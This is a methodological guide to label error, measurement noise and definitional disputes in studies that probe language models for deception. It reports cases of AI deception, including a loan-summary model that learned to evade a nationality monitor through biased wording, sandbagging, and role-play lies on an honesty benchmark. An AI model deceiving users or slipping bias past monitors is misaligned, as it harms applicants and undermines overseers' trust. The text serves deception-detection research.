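In a steering experiment, the label is often the outcome. The researcher knows which responses the model gave under steering, but a judge decides which of them are deceptive. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the deceptive responses and 80% of the honest ones. If the judge is equally accurate with and without steering, the measured difference in deception rates is the true difference multiplied by 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* describes a similar case, a medical trial with 2,512 participants in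 which software read health records to find out whether doctors had discussed the goals of care. With perfect labels, the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With 80% accuracy on both kinds of record, the smallest detectable difference was still below 10 points, which is consistent with the 5.4/0.6 = 9 points calculated from the same formula. A study with 40 transcripts, unlike a trial of that size, is too small to tolerate such a loss of sensitivity.

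### Rare behaviour

α and β describe the labelled groups. They can be very different from the rate at which the labeller makes mistakes, especially when one category is rare.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a labeller gets 95% of each category right. The labeller will mark 19 of the 20 deceptive transcripts as deceptive, along with 49 of the 980 honest ones. Of the 68 transcripts in the "deceptive" group, 49 are honest, so α is 0.72. Only one of the 932 transcripts in the "honest" group is deceptive, so β is about 0.001. The attenuation factor is 0.28, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.99 appears to have 0.64. Menon and colleagues give a conversion that amounts to

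$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\rho_H}{(1-\pi)\,\rho_H+\pi(1-\rho_D)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\pi\,\rho_D}{\pi\,\rho_D+(1-\pi)(1-\rho_H)}$$

where π is the true share of deceptive transcripts, ρ_H is the chance that the labeller gets an honest transcript wrong, and ρ_D is the chance of getting a deceptive one wrong.

Edwards and colleagues calculated how wrong diagnoses change the number of patients needed for a genetic study of Alzheimer's disease, assuming that 2% of people have it. With correct diagnoses, the study needed 486 patients. If doctors wrongly diagnosed 1% of healthy people with the disease, it needed 921, because about a third of the "patients" would then be healthy. In another calculation, with 250 patients, 250 controls and a disease that affects 1% of people, the same 1% error cut power from 99% to 33%. Missing 15% of the true cases instead left power at about 99%. So when misbehaviour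 is rare, checking the transcripts labelled deceptive is much more important than checking those labelled honest, at least when the aim is to compare the two groups.

### Low false-positive rates

For a claim about false positives, the errors in the honest group matter most. The false-positive rate doesn't shrink towards a middle value as AUROC does. A probe flags some of the really honest transcripts in the "honest" group and, if it works, most of the really deceptive ones:

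$$\text{apparent false-positive rate} = (1-\beta)\times\text{true false-positive rate} + \beta\times\text{detection rate}$$

If 1% of the transcripts labelled "honest" are really deceptive, a perfect detector flags exactly those and appears to have a false-positive rate of 1%. A probe that catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and has a true false-positive rate of 0.1% also appears to have a rate of about 1%, ten times the true figure. A probe with the same true rate that catches only 50% of deceptive transcripts looks better, with an apparent rate of 0.6%, because it misses more of the mislabelled ones.

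The problem gets worse if the researcher uses these labels to set the probe's threshold. To bring the apparent false positive rate down to 0.5%, the probe has to miss at least half of the deceptive transcripts mislabeled as honest. If those transcripts are typical, it will also miss at least half of all deceptive transcripts. The researcher would conclude that the probe is insensitive, although the misses result from setting the threshold on data with one wrong label in a hundred.

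The previous section's check for a false-positive rate below 1% needed about 300 honest transcripts with no false alarms. If 3 of the 300 are mislabeled and actually deceptive, a perfect probe will flag them and fail the check. The same errors lower its AUROC only from 1 to 0.995, so labels can be accurate enough for measuring AUROC but not for setting a strict alarm threshold.

### Errors related to the measurement

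None of these formulas works for systematic errors, which can create a difference where none exists.

A hypothetical dataset has 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, and the word "secretly" occurs in half of each. A probe flags 80% of the transcripts that contain the word and 20% of those that don't. It has learned nothing about deception, so the true difference in flag rate between deceptive and honest transcripts is zero. A judge model labels 80% of the transcripts correctly, but its errors depend on the word. It labels 20 of the 50 honest transcripts that contain the word as deceptive, and 20 of the 50 deceptive transcripts that lack it as honest.

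| Label from the judge | With "secretly" | Without | Share flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" (100) | 70 | 30 | 62% |
| "Honest" (100) | 30 | 70 | 38% |

The shared reaction to one word produces the entire 24-point gap, which has a p-value below 0.001. Random errors at the same 20% rate would have left the expected gap at zero.

Probes react to wording. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes that detect sandbagging, sycophancy and bias, then removed the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or reasoning in which the model mentioned it. This lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

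This experiment changed the text but not the labels, so it doesn't measure label error or show that any of the original labels were wrong. A model that writes "I will answer badly on purpose" may well be sandbagging. If it is, a probe that reacts to the sentence is correct, though a person could have found the same thing by reading. The finding is still a warning for studies that use labels from a judge model, because the judge reads the same text and a misleading phrase can cause errors in both the judge's labels and the probe's output.

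Training may also affect how much a probe relies on wording. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes were fragile when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles reached a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. This result makes it less likely that the probe relies on a single turn of phrase, but the judge may still do so.

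Research on hallucination, where a model makes a claim that its source documents don't support, provides direct evidence of inflation. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) scored several detectors against careful human labels and then against four sets of worse ones. The table gives the accuracy of two of the detectors, a language model given a written prompt and three examples, and a smaller model that they fine-tuned on human labels.

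| Test labels | Prompted detector | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human labels | 0.738 | 0.727 |
| Labels from a judge model | 0.930 | 0.685 |
| 15% replaced by the labels of dissenting annotators, chosen as whole people | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| 15% replaced by dissenting labels, chosen at random | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.656 | 0.605 |

The judge model agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time. The prompted detector used nearly the same prompt as the judge, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, and every shared mistake counted as a correct answer. The fine-tuned detector had no such advantage, and its accuracy fell. Anyone who had only the judge's labels would have concluded that the prompted detector was far better, when the two detectors were about equally good.

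Flipping 15% of the labels at random should lower the prompted detector's accuracy from 0.738 to 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.738 = 0.667, which is close to the measured 0.656. Realistic annotator errors lowered accuracy less. Chen and colleagues suggest that people tend to disagree about hard examples, which the detectors often get wrong anyway, so a changed label helps a detector about as often as it hurts. Random flips also change the labels of easy examples, which the detectors usually get right, so those changes mostly lower accuracy. If that is right, applying the attenuation factor to ordinary human disagreement will tend to overestimate the loss.

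You can't tell from a single error rate which of these situations a study is in. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best score any classifier could reach, lists as a limitation that its model of wrong labels doesn't cover errors that depend arbitrarily on the individual example, and that handling them would take additional structure. For the same reason, correcting a measured difference by dividing it by the attenuation factor is safe only when the errors are random.

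### Errors in training labels

So far, the wrong labels have been in the data used to test a finished probe, where they distort the score however good the probe is. Wrong labels in the training data can make the probe itself worse, but a test set with correct labels will still accurately measure how good it is.

Random label errors in the training data may do surprisingly little damage to a probe like the first section's, which is the scaled difference between two average activations. The errors multiply that difference by a. On average this shortens the vector without changing its direction, and scaling removes the change in length. But the sampling noise doesn't shrink with the difference, so finding the direction equally well takes roughly 1/a² times as many training examples. At 10% errors in each group, that is 56% more.

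van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that a classifier of this type is robust when every label has the same chance of being flipped, as long as the chance is below one half. They also proved that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, gives most standard classifiers the same protection. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, has no such guarantee without the penalty. An earlier result that they cite describes a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which any rate of random flips reduces methods like logistic regression to guessing. That is a worst case, built for the proof, and real activations may be much kinder.

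In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes with flipped training labels on 113 datasets with two categories each. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. The researchers thought a probe restricted to such features might be less easily misled by bad labels. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels in 11 steps and tested the probes on labels they hadn't flipped. At 50%, the training labels carry no information. On average across the datasets, the feature-based probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression at any level of flipping.

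Kantamneni and colleagues compared two kinds of probe, so a researcher with 40 transcripts can't use their result to work out how many wrong labels are tolerable. In their standard set-up, the probes had up to 1,024 training examples. Unflipped labels can also be wrong, and the team concluded that one of the datasets, CoLA, was partly mislabelled. Researchers normally choose between probes by their scores on held-back training data, but here those data also contained flipped labels, so the team fixed both probes in advance.

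The flips were also random. Two studies that adjusted a whole network to classify text, instead of fitting a probe, suggest that training errors with a pattern are worse. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) trained on news articles in four categories and found that accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong. The errors were spread evenly over the three wrong categories, so the right one was still the most common label for each kind of article (30% against 23% for each of the others). They then used articles in Hausa with labels from simple rules, such as "Africa" for any text that names an African country or capital. About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%. The Hausa dataset was also about fifty times smaller, so the type of error may not explain all of the difference. But the researchers found a plausible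 reason for it to matter. The network fitted randomly wrong labels much more slowly than correct ones, while it fitted the rules' mistakes at a similar rate to correct labels, probably because a network can learn a rule.

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two types of error on the same data. They trained a model to choose between options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message, and tested it on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

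| Training labels replaced | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, by a random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20%, by a random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40%, by a random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20%, by the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

At the same rate of 20%, confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones. But each row is a single training run, and the researchers used the test messages to decide which options were easily confused, which may exaggerate the difference. Language models wrote all the messages and labels, so these weren't human errors. When Chen and colleagues trained their fine-tuned detector on labels with real annotator disagreements, they found no significant difference from random flips, although they write in their introduction that errors tied to particular examples do more harm. The danger seems to come from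 errors that follow a rule simple enough to learn, and human errors may or may not follow one.

The labelling rule for the virus questions in the first section is an example from deception research, because it counted openly admitted obstruction as deception. If the training set contained enough of those transcripts, a probe could learn to detect resistance to the user instead of deception.

Cross-validation uses the same labels for training and testing, so random errors both make the probe worse and lower its measured score. Systematic errors can be much harder to notice, because the probe learns the labeller's mistakes from four fifths of the data and scores higher for repeating them on the rest. A cross-validated AUROC of 0.95 may therefore only mean that the probe has learned to predict the labeller's decisions.

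## Checking and repairing the labels

To find mistakes like these, someone has to read the transcripts again, without knowing what the probe made of them.

### A labelling procedure

For a study the size of the running example, the steps are:

1. Write the definition before anyone labels. It should state what the labeller may look at (the system prompt, the model's private reasoning, or only the reply) and what must be present. One workable version is "the model tells the user something false after stating or using the correct information earlier in the transcript". Two people can check both halves of that. They can't check "the model intends to mislead" in the same way.
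2. List the borderline cases and decide each one. Common ones are a true reply that leaves out the fact the user needs, a lie that the model retracts in the next sentence, a lie told by a character in a story, and a wrong answer from a model that may not know the right one. Labellers also need an "unclear" option, and the researcher should decide in advance what to do with those transcripts.
3. Have two people label every transcript separately, in shuffled order. Hide the probe scores, the existing labels and, in a steering study, which responses were steered. A reader who knows that the probe flagged a transcript will look harder for a lie in it.
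4. Measure agreement before the two readers talk to each other.
5. Settle the disagreements by going back to the definition, still without the probe scores. A third person decides if the readers can't. When a disagreement exposes a gap in the definition, fill the gap and reread every transcript that the new wording could affect.
6. Record both original labels, the final label, the reason for each change, and whether anyone had seen the results by then. Rechecking only the transcripts that hurt the result introduces a bias of its own, and the record lets a reader see whether that happened.

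Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) give an example of a list of borderline cases in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. Their dataset, CoLA, contains 10,657 English sentences from linguistics publications, which they labelled acceptable or unacceptable, mostly following the original authors' judgments. They left out sentences that break only a schoolroom rule, such as the one against ending with a preposition, because native speakers don't pick up such rules naturally. They also left out sentences with invented words such as "arrivable". They dropped sentences that a linguist had marked with one question mark and labelled those with two as unacceptable. A second labeller could apply any of these rules, even while disagreeing with it.

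### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two readers label the 40 transcripts as follows.

| | Reader B: deceptive | Reader B: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: deceptive** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Reader A: honest** | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | 18 | 22 | 40 |

They agree on 34 transcripts, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had read anything. Reader A uses "deceptive" 50% of the time and reader B 45%, so two people handing out labels at random at those rates would agree on 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 50% of transcripts. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers covered:

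$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.85-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.70$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 40 transcripts, the standard error of kappa is about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If two readers each label 95% of both categories correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 90.5% of transcripts whatever the mix. Kappa is 0.81 when half the transcripts are deceptive but 0.25 when only 2% are, because two readers who nearly always answer "honest" would agree on 87% by chance. Fixed cut-offs for a "good" kappa are therefore not much use, and a paper should report the count for each of the four combinations of the two readers' answers.

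### Agreement and accuracy

With two categories, exactly one reader is wrong whenever the two disagree. This gives an exact relation:

average error rate of the two readers = half the disagreement rate + share of transcripts on which both are wrong

For the table above, the readers' average error rate is 7.5% plus an unknown amount. If the readers were equally accurate and erred independently, the unknown part would be under 1% and each reader's error rate would be about 8%. But readers who follow the same flawed rule make the same mistakes. Two people could apply the faulty rule for the virus questions and reach a kappa of 1 while mislabelling every openly admitted wrong answer.

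Language models are a cheap source of extra labellers, but they share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, and concluded that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The design effect formula for repeated runs gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel from seven model families was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

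Choosing more accurate judges may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples, which shows how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A researcher with a few days to spend on labels will probably learn more from building this set than from adding a fourth or fifth judge.

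### Three models against the linguists

CoLA is also a good test of whether a vote among models can correct human labels. Kantamneni and colleagues began to doubt the dataset when a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled acceptable. Ordinary logistic regression picked out such sentences too. Some labels do look plainly wrong, such as the one marking "He will can go" as acceptable. The team asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority verdict, which the team treated as correct, contradicted 25% of the labels.

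In the earlier human check, Warstadt and colleagues had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 sentences. The students' majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels, a smaller share than the models contradicted. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% intervals are roughly 8% to 18% for the students and 22% to 28% for the models. If the two samples of sentences are comparable, the students and the models must disagree on at least 12% of sentences, and one of the two groups is wrong each time.

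Label error also explains only part of the students' 13%. Warstadt and colleagues estimated that scanning had damaged 1–2% of sentences. They attributed the other 11 points to missing context and to dialect differences between an example's author and the student judging it. The students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time but with the published labels only 86% of the time. This fits that explanation, though each student's own vote counted towards the majority.

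One example that Kantamneni and colleagues print suggests that the models' vote is not a better standard than CoLA's labels. The vote rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did." English speakers do move a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, so CoLA's label of acceptable is correct. Linguists collect rare but valid constructions like this one, and three models trained on similar text may well all misclassify them. The vote is useful for finding labels to recheck, but the 25% is a rate of disagreement, and the true error rate could be much lower.

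The team then trained three classifiers on the original labels and scored them against the vote on held-out sentences. All three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the disputed sentences, where the vote and the original label differ, the single feature did best, a probe with 128 features came second, and logistic regression on the raw activations did worst.

That comparison does not fairly test which classifier is better, because agreeing with the vote on a disputed sentence means contradicting the original label. The original labels therefore score 0% on these sentences, while a coin toss scores 50%. The table shows two invented classifiers on 1,000 sentences, of which 250 are disputed.

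| | Matches the vote on 750 undisputed | On 250 disputed | On all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 750 | 0 | 75% |
| Classifier A | 700 | 50 | 75% |
| Classifier B | 600 | 150 | 75% |
| Coin toss | 375 | 125 | 50% |

Classifier B gets three times as many disputed sentences right as classifier A, but it gets as many undisputed sentences wrong as it gets disputed ones right. This is true of any classifier that is as accurate overall as the original labels. When A or B contradicts a label, the vote also contradicts it only half the time.

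A high score on disputed items shows that a classifier hasn't simply copied its training labels, which is useful to know when looking for dataset errors. But to rank classifiers, someone would have to relabel a random sample of all the sentences without seeing the old labels or the vote.

### How many labels to check

A researcher who inherits a large labelled dataset will usually check a random sample. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a clean audit leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

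$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 30, e is 9.5%, so even if 30 checks find no errors, almost one label in ten could still be wrong. In the previous section, an error rate of about that size raised the required sample size from 25 per group to 41. The table gives the upper limits for larger audits and for audits that find one or two errors.

| Random checks | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
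|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

An audit should sample each labelled group separately. In the previous section's example of rare behaviour, only 5% of all 1,000 labels were wrong, but 49 of the 68 transcripts labelled "deceptive" were honest. A random sample of 30 labels from the whole dataset would have about a one in five chance of containing no errors, and on average only two of the 30 would come from the "deceptive" group. In this case it makes sense to read all 68 "deceptive" transcripts.

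The formula also applies only when the dataset is much larger than the audit. Suppose a researcher checks 30 of 40 transcripts and finds no errors. If two of the 40 labels were wrong, the chance that both were among the ten unread transcripts would be 10/40 × 9/39, or 5.8%. That is above 5%, so the audit can't rule out two wrong labels with 95% confidence. Ruling out even one wrong label at that confidence takes 38 clean checks, and checking the last two adds little work.

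Ruling out five or more wrong labels among 100 examples takes 45 checks that find no errors, and more if any check finds one. A dataset of up to about 100 examples should therefore be checked in full. In a larger dataset, any group of up to about that size, usually the positives, should also be checked in full. A full check also repairs the labels, whereas a sample only estimates how many are wrong. At ten minutes per transcript, two readers need a combined 13 hours or so for the running example. Whether to use those hours for new transcripts instead depends on the resources each option requires.

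### Looking for errors where a model is surprised

When errors are rare, random checks of a dataset of thousands find few of them per hour. It is quicker to start with the labels to which a good model assigns the lowest probability. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) came across this in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, while working on how to choose which test items to label so that a few labels give a good estimate of a model's average loss. Their method reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% across many set-ups, compared with random selection. However, it performed poorly on a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was used both to choose the items and as the model being tested.

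To find out why, they looked at the items with the highest negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A value above 5 means p is below 0.7%, and a value above 3 means p is below 5%. Of the 45 items above 5, 75% were mislabelled, as were 67% of the 136 items above 3. When they removed all 136, active testing worked again.

That is about 91 wrong labels from 136 readings. If the pool of 10,000 had no other errors, 136 random readings would have found about one.

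The search can't show how many errors there are in total, because nobody inspected the other 9,864 items and the 67% can't be extrapolated to them. If a model makes the same mistake as the labeller, it gives the wrong label a high probability, so the search tends to miss systematic errors, which do the most harm. It also misses wrong labels on ambiguous items, where the model gives both answers a fair probability. A random audit of the remaining items would address these gaps, although even if 300 checks found no errors, there could still be almost 100 among those items.

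Deleting the surprising items instead of relabelling them would make the model look better than it is, because about 45 of the 136 had correct labels and the model was confidently wrong on those. Similarly, the probe under test shouldn't be used to select which labels to recheck, because every correction would then tend to raise its score.

### When the definition is in dispute

Everything so far assumes that careful readers with enough time would find the right label. Smith and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. The definition excludes honest mistakes and false statements made with no intent to mislead. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do, but the transcript contains only what it wrote.

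Strategic deception can be hard to tell from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives its predator without any theory of what the predator thinks, whereas a poker player who bluffs is acting on such a theory. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from those countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, but the researchers consider it more likely, in such a narrow task, that it had picked up a habit of harsh wording. They suggest varying the situation to test this. A dog that whines at the door in order to play outside, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably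 just learned that whining gets the door opened.

Role-play can also make labels unreliable. In one prompt from MASK, the honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice, then assured the president that all was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character's lies as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone. The researchers asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. All except the smallest, Gemma, rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed a safety researcher.

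Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not assess whether a scenario is real until someone asks. The same doubt applies to the trading-bot scenario, where the model plays a character called Alpha.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and call the model deceptive when it says the opposite in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which looks like a lie. But telling it to stop role-playing didn't bring back its usual identity. The same request almost always worked after a MASK prompt, and it also worked when the system prompt said "Pretend you are" Qwen. The researchers conclude that the version without "pretend" had probably changed the model's belief, in which case its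 answer was honest. They thought it less likely that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the "pretend" version was an instruction too.

They trace all of this to missing evidence. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and its only behaviour in a chat is producing text.

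The worst part for a small study is that these errors affect whole groups of transcripts at once. If role-play isn't deception, then every role-play transcript labeled "deceptive" is mislabeled for the same reason, and a second reader using the same definition will not notice.

### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues go through several workarounds and find each one useful but incomplete.

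- Labelling from the model's written reasoning is usually unambiguous when the model states a plan to deceive. But it marks all unspoken deception as honest, and a probe trained on such labels may only detect talk about deceiving.
- Training a false belief into a model should make its beliefs known. The training doesn't always take, though, and checking whether it has raises the same questions as before.
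- Studying agents at work offers actions that can contradict words. It also adds more possible explanations for what happened.
- A detector built on simple cases may generalise to strategic ones, but without labelled strategic cases nobody can tell.

An appendix to the same paper proposes a way to test a lie detector without labeling individual statements as lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. The detector must do more than identify a role that goes with lying, such as the werewolf in the party game Werewolf.

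A simpler label is known falsehood, which applies when the model says something it believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and two readers can check most of what the label requires. They can look up whether the statement is false and ask the model the same question several times in a neutral setting to see whether it knows the answer. Smith and colleagues point out that role-play and changed beliefs still complicate the label.

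Checking for known falsehoods also misses deception that contains no false statement. The loan summaries, for example, may have been accurate in every detail. As a partial remedy, the researchers suggest questioning the model afterwards and checking its answers for known falsehoods.

The labels also depend on how much of a reply the rule checks for falsehoods. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents, and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model answered that they did, then invented reassuring details, such as that the problem was nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK checks only one statement per scenario, here whether the staff know, so it labelled the reply honest. A judge model that read the whole transcript labelled it a lie. Across the whole benchmark, agreement between such a judge and the MASK labels was low, and when Smith and colleagues read the transcripts, they often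 agreed with the judge. They don't recommend using its verdicts as the reference labels, partly because the judge would then score 100% by definition in any comparison with a probe.

Some experimental evidence supports narrower labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on pairs in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The label is certain because the researcher writes the instruction, but it records that instruction and not the model's intent. A generic pair of instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The mean rose to 0.797 when the team picked, for each dataset, the best of 23 pairs written for particular behaviours such as bluffing or concealment, but this figure is inflated because they picked after seeing the scores. A single probe chosen on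 held-out examples reached 0.721. The best instructions differed between datasets, so a study that pools several kinds of deception under one label may be averaging over quite different signals.

For the 40 transcripts, the two readers could answer four separate questions instead of choosing between "deceptive" and "honest":

- Did the model say something false?
- Did it give the right answer in a neutral setting?
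- Had the prompt asked it to play a part?
- Did it admit the falsehood in the same reply?

The researcher then uses the answers to define the positive group, for instance as known falsehoods outside role-play that the model didn't admit. A reader who thinks role-play should count can regroup the transcripts and redo the comparison. If the flag rates still differ, the study has shown that the probe responds to known falsehood in these scenarios. Further evidence would be needed to claim that the probe detects strategic deception.

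## Making each measurement more precise

Even if every label is now correct, a transcript's measurement can change when the researcher repeats a step that comes before scoring. Rescoring the 40 finished transcripts with the same probe gives practically the same numbers.

| Step repeated | What can change |
|---|---|
| Sampling the model's reply | The model lies in one run and tells the truth in the next |
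| Wording the prompt | A paraphrase with the same meaning leads to different behaviour |
| Training the probe | Another draw of training examples gives different weights |
| Choosing the layer and token | The same transcript gets a different score |
| Asking a judge model | The same reply gets a different rating |

For a linear probe, the random seed matters mainly because it determines which examples go into training. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution for a given training set, so retraining on the same examples should give the same probe. The researcher chooses the layer and token, so averaging over 30 layers measures a different quantity and doesn't make the measurement at layer 15 more precise. It is better to choose both on separate transcripts and report results for the neighbouring layers too.

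A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) showed two OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers and asked each model 50 times per pair which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict on that pair. At that rate, the judge in the first section's steering study would depart from its usual verdict in one or two of the 10 cases. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and used fairly old, small models, so this figure is probably pessimistic. The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some of the inconsistency may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

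### Repeatable but wrong

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to measure. Repeating a measurement tests only its reliability. For example, a probe that reacts to the word "secretly" will give the same transcript the same score every time, even though it does not measure deception.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge model scored 20 responses twice, with identical results. But the error rate in the main study was 4.72%. The paper also points out that asking a judge again with the same instructions can't show how much the scores depend on their wording.

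Even exact measurements may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute the logical function XOR. The network was small enough to list all its possible circuits, and many of them reproduced its behaviour without error. Individual circuits also had several valid interpretations. The measurements contained no noise, so greater precision could not have helped to choose between these explanations.

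### Prompts and samples per prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model deceives in a certain kind of situation. The researcher writes n prompts and samples m replies to each. Let B be the variance between prompts in the true deception rate, and W the average variance between replies to the same prompt. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

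For example, a between-prompt variance of B = 0.04 and a within-prompt variance of W = 0.16 would fit a model that deceives in 28% of runs overall, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts. With 20 prompts and one reply each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is 0.04/20 + 0.16/20 = 0.01, so the standard error is 0.10.

| Prompts | Replies to each | Total replies | Standard error |
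|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.053 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.045 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 |

Repeated sampling can't remove B because it only adds information about the prompts already in the study. If those 20 prompts happen to be unusually tempting, with an average deception rate of 35%, then unlimited replies will give exactly 35%, when the rate over all such prompts is 28%. Only new prompts can correct that. (This is the design effect for repeated runs in another form, with ρ = B/(B + W) = 0.2.)

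For a fixed number of replies, new prompts are therefore always at least as good as repeats. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as k replies, the most economical number of replies per prompt is

$$m = \sqrt{k\,\frac{W}{B}}$$

With the values above and k = 25, m is 10. But if a person has to label every reply, each reply takes a lot of work too, so k may be close to 1, in which case two replies per prompt are enough.

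A researcher can estimate both variances from a pilot with two or more replies per prompt. W is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. To estimate B, the researcher subtracts W/m from the variance of the prompts' observed rates, because sampling noise in each rate inflates that variance. With ten replies per prompt, the observed variance would be around 0.056, of which 0.016 is noise.

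When the answer is a single letter and the model does no reasoning first, Miller recommends reading off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. This takes less compute and removes W. In the example, 20 prompts would then give a standard error of 0.045 after one pass each. Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually read these probabilities too.

Miller advises against a similar shortcut, lowering the temperature, which is the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At normal temperature, B is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question scores 0 or 1 and B rises to 1/4. This removes the variation between replies but triples the variation between questions, which resampling cannot reduce. Lowering the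 temperature can also shift the average score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

### When both conditions use the same prompts

In a steering experiment, the researcher usually runs the same prompts with and without steering. B is then the variance between prompts in the *effect* of steering, because anything that raises the deception rate equally in both conditions cancels out. W doubles because both replies are random.

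Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between prompts, so B = 0.01 and W = 0.32. With 20 prompts, going from one reply per condition to ten reduces the standard error from 0.13 to 0.046. This is a bigger improvement than in the previous example, where the same change reduced it from 0.10 to 0.053.

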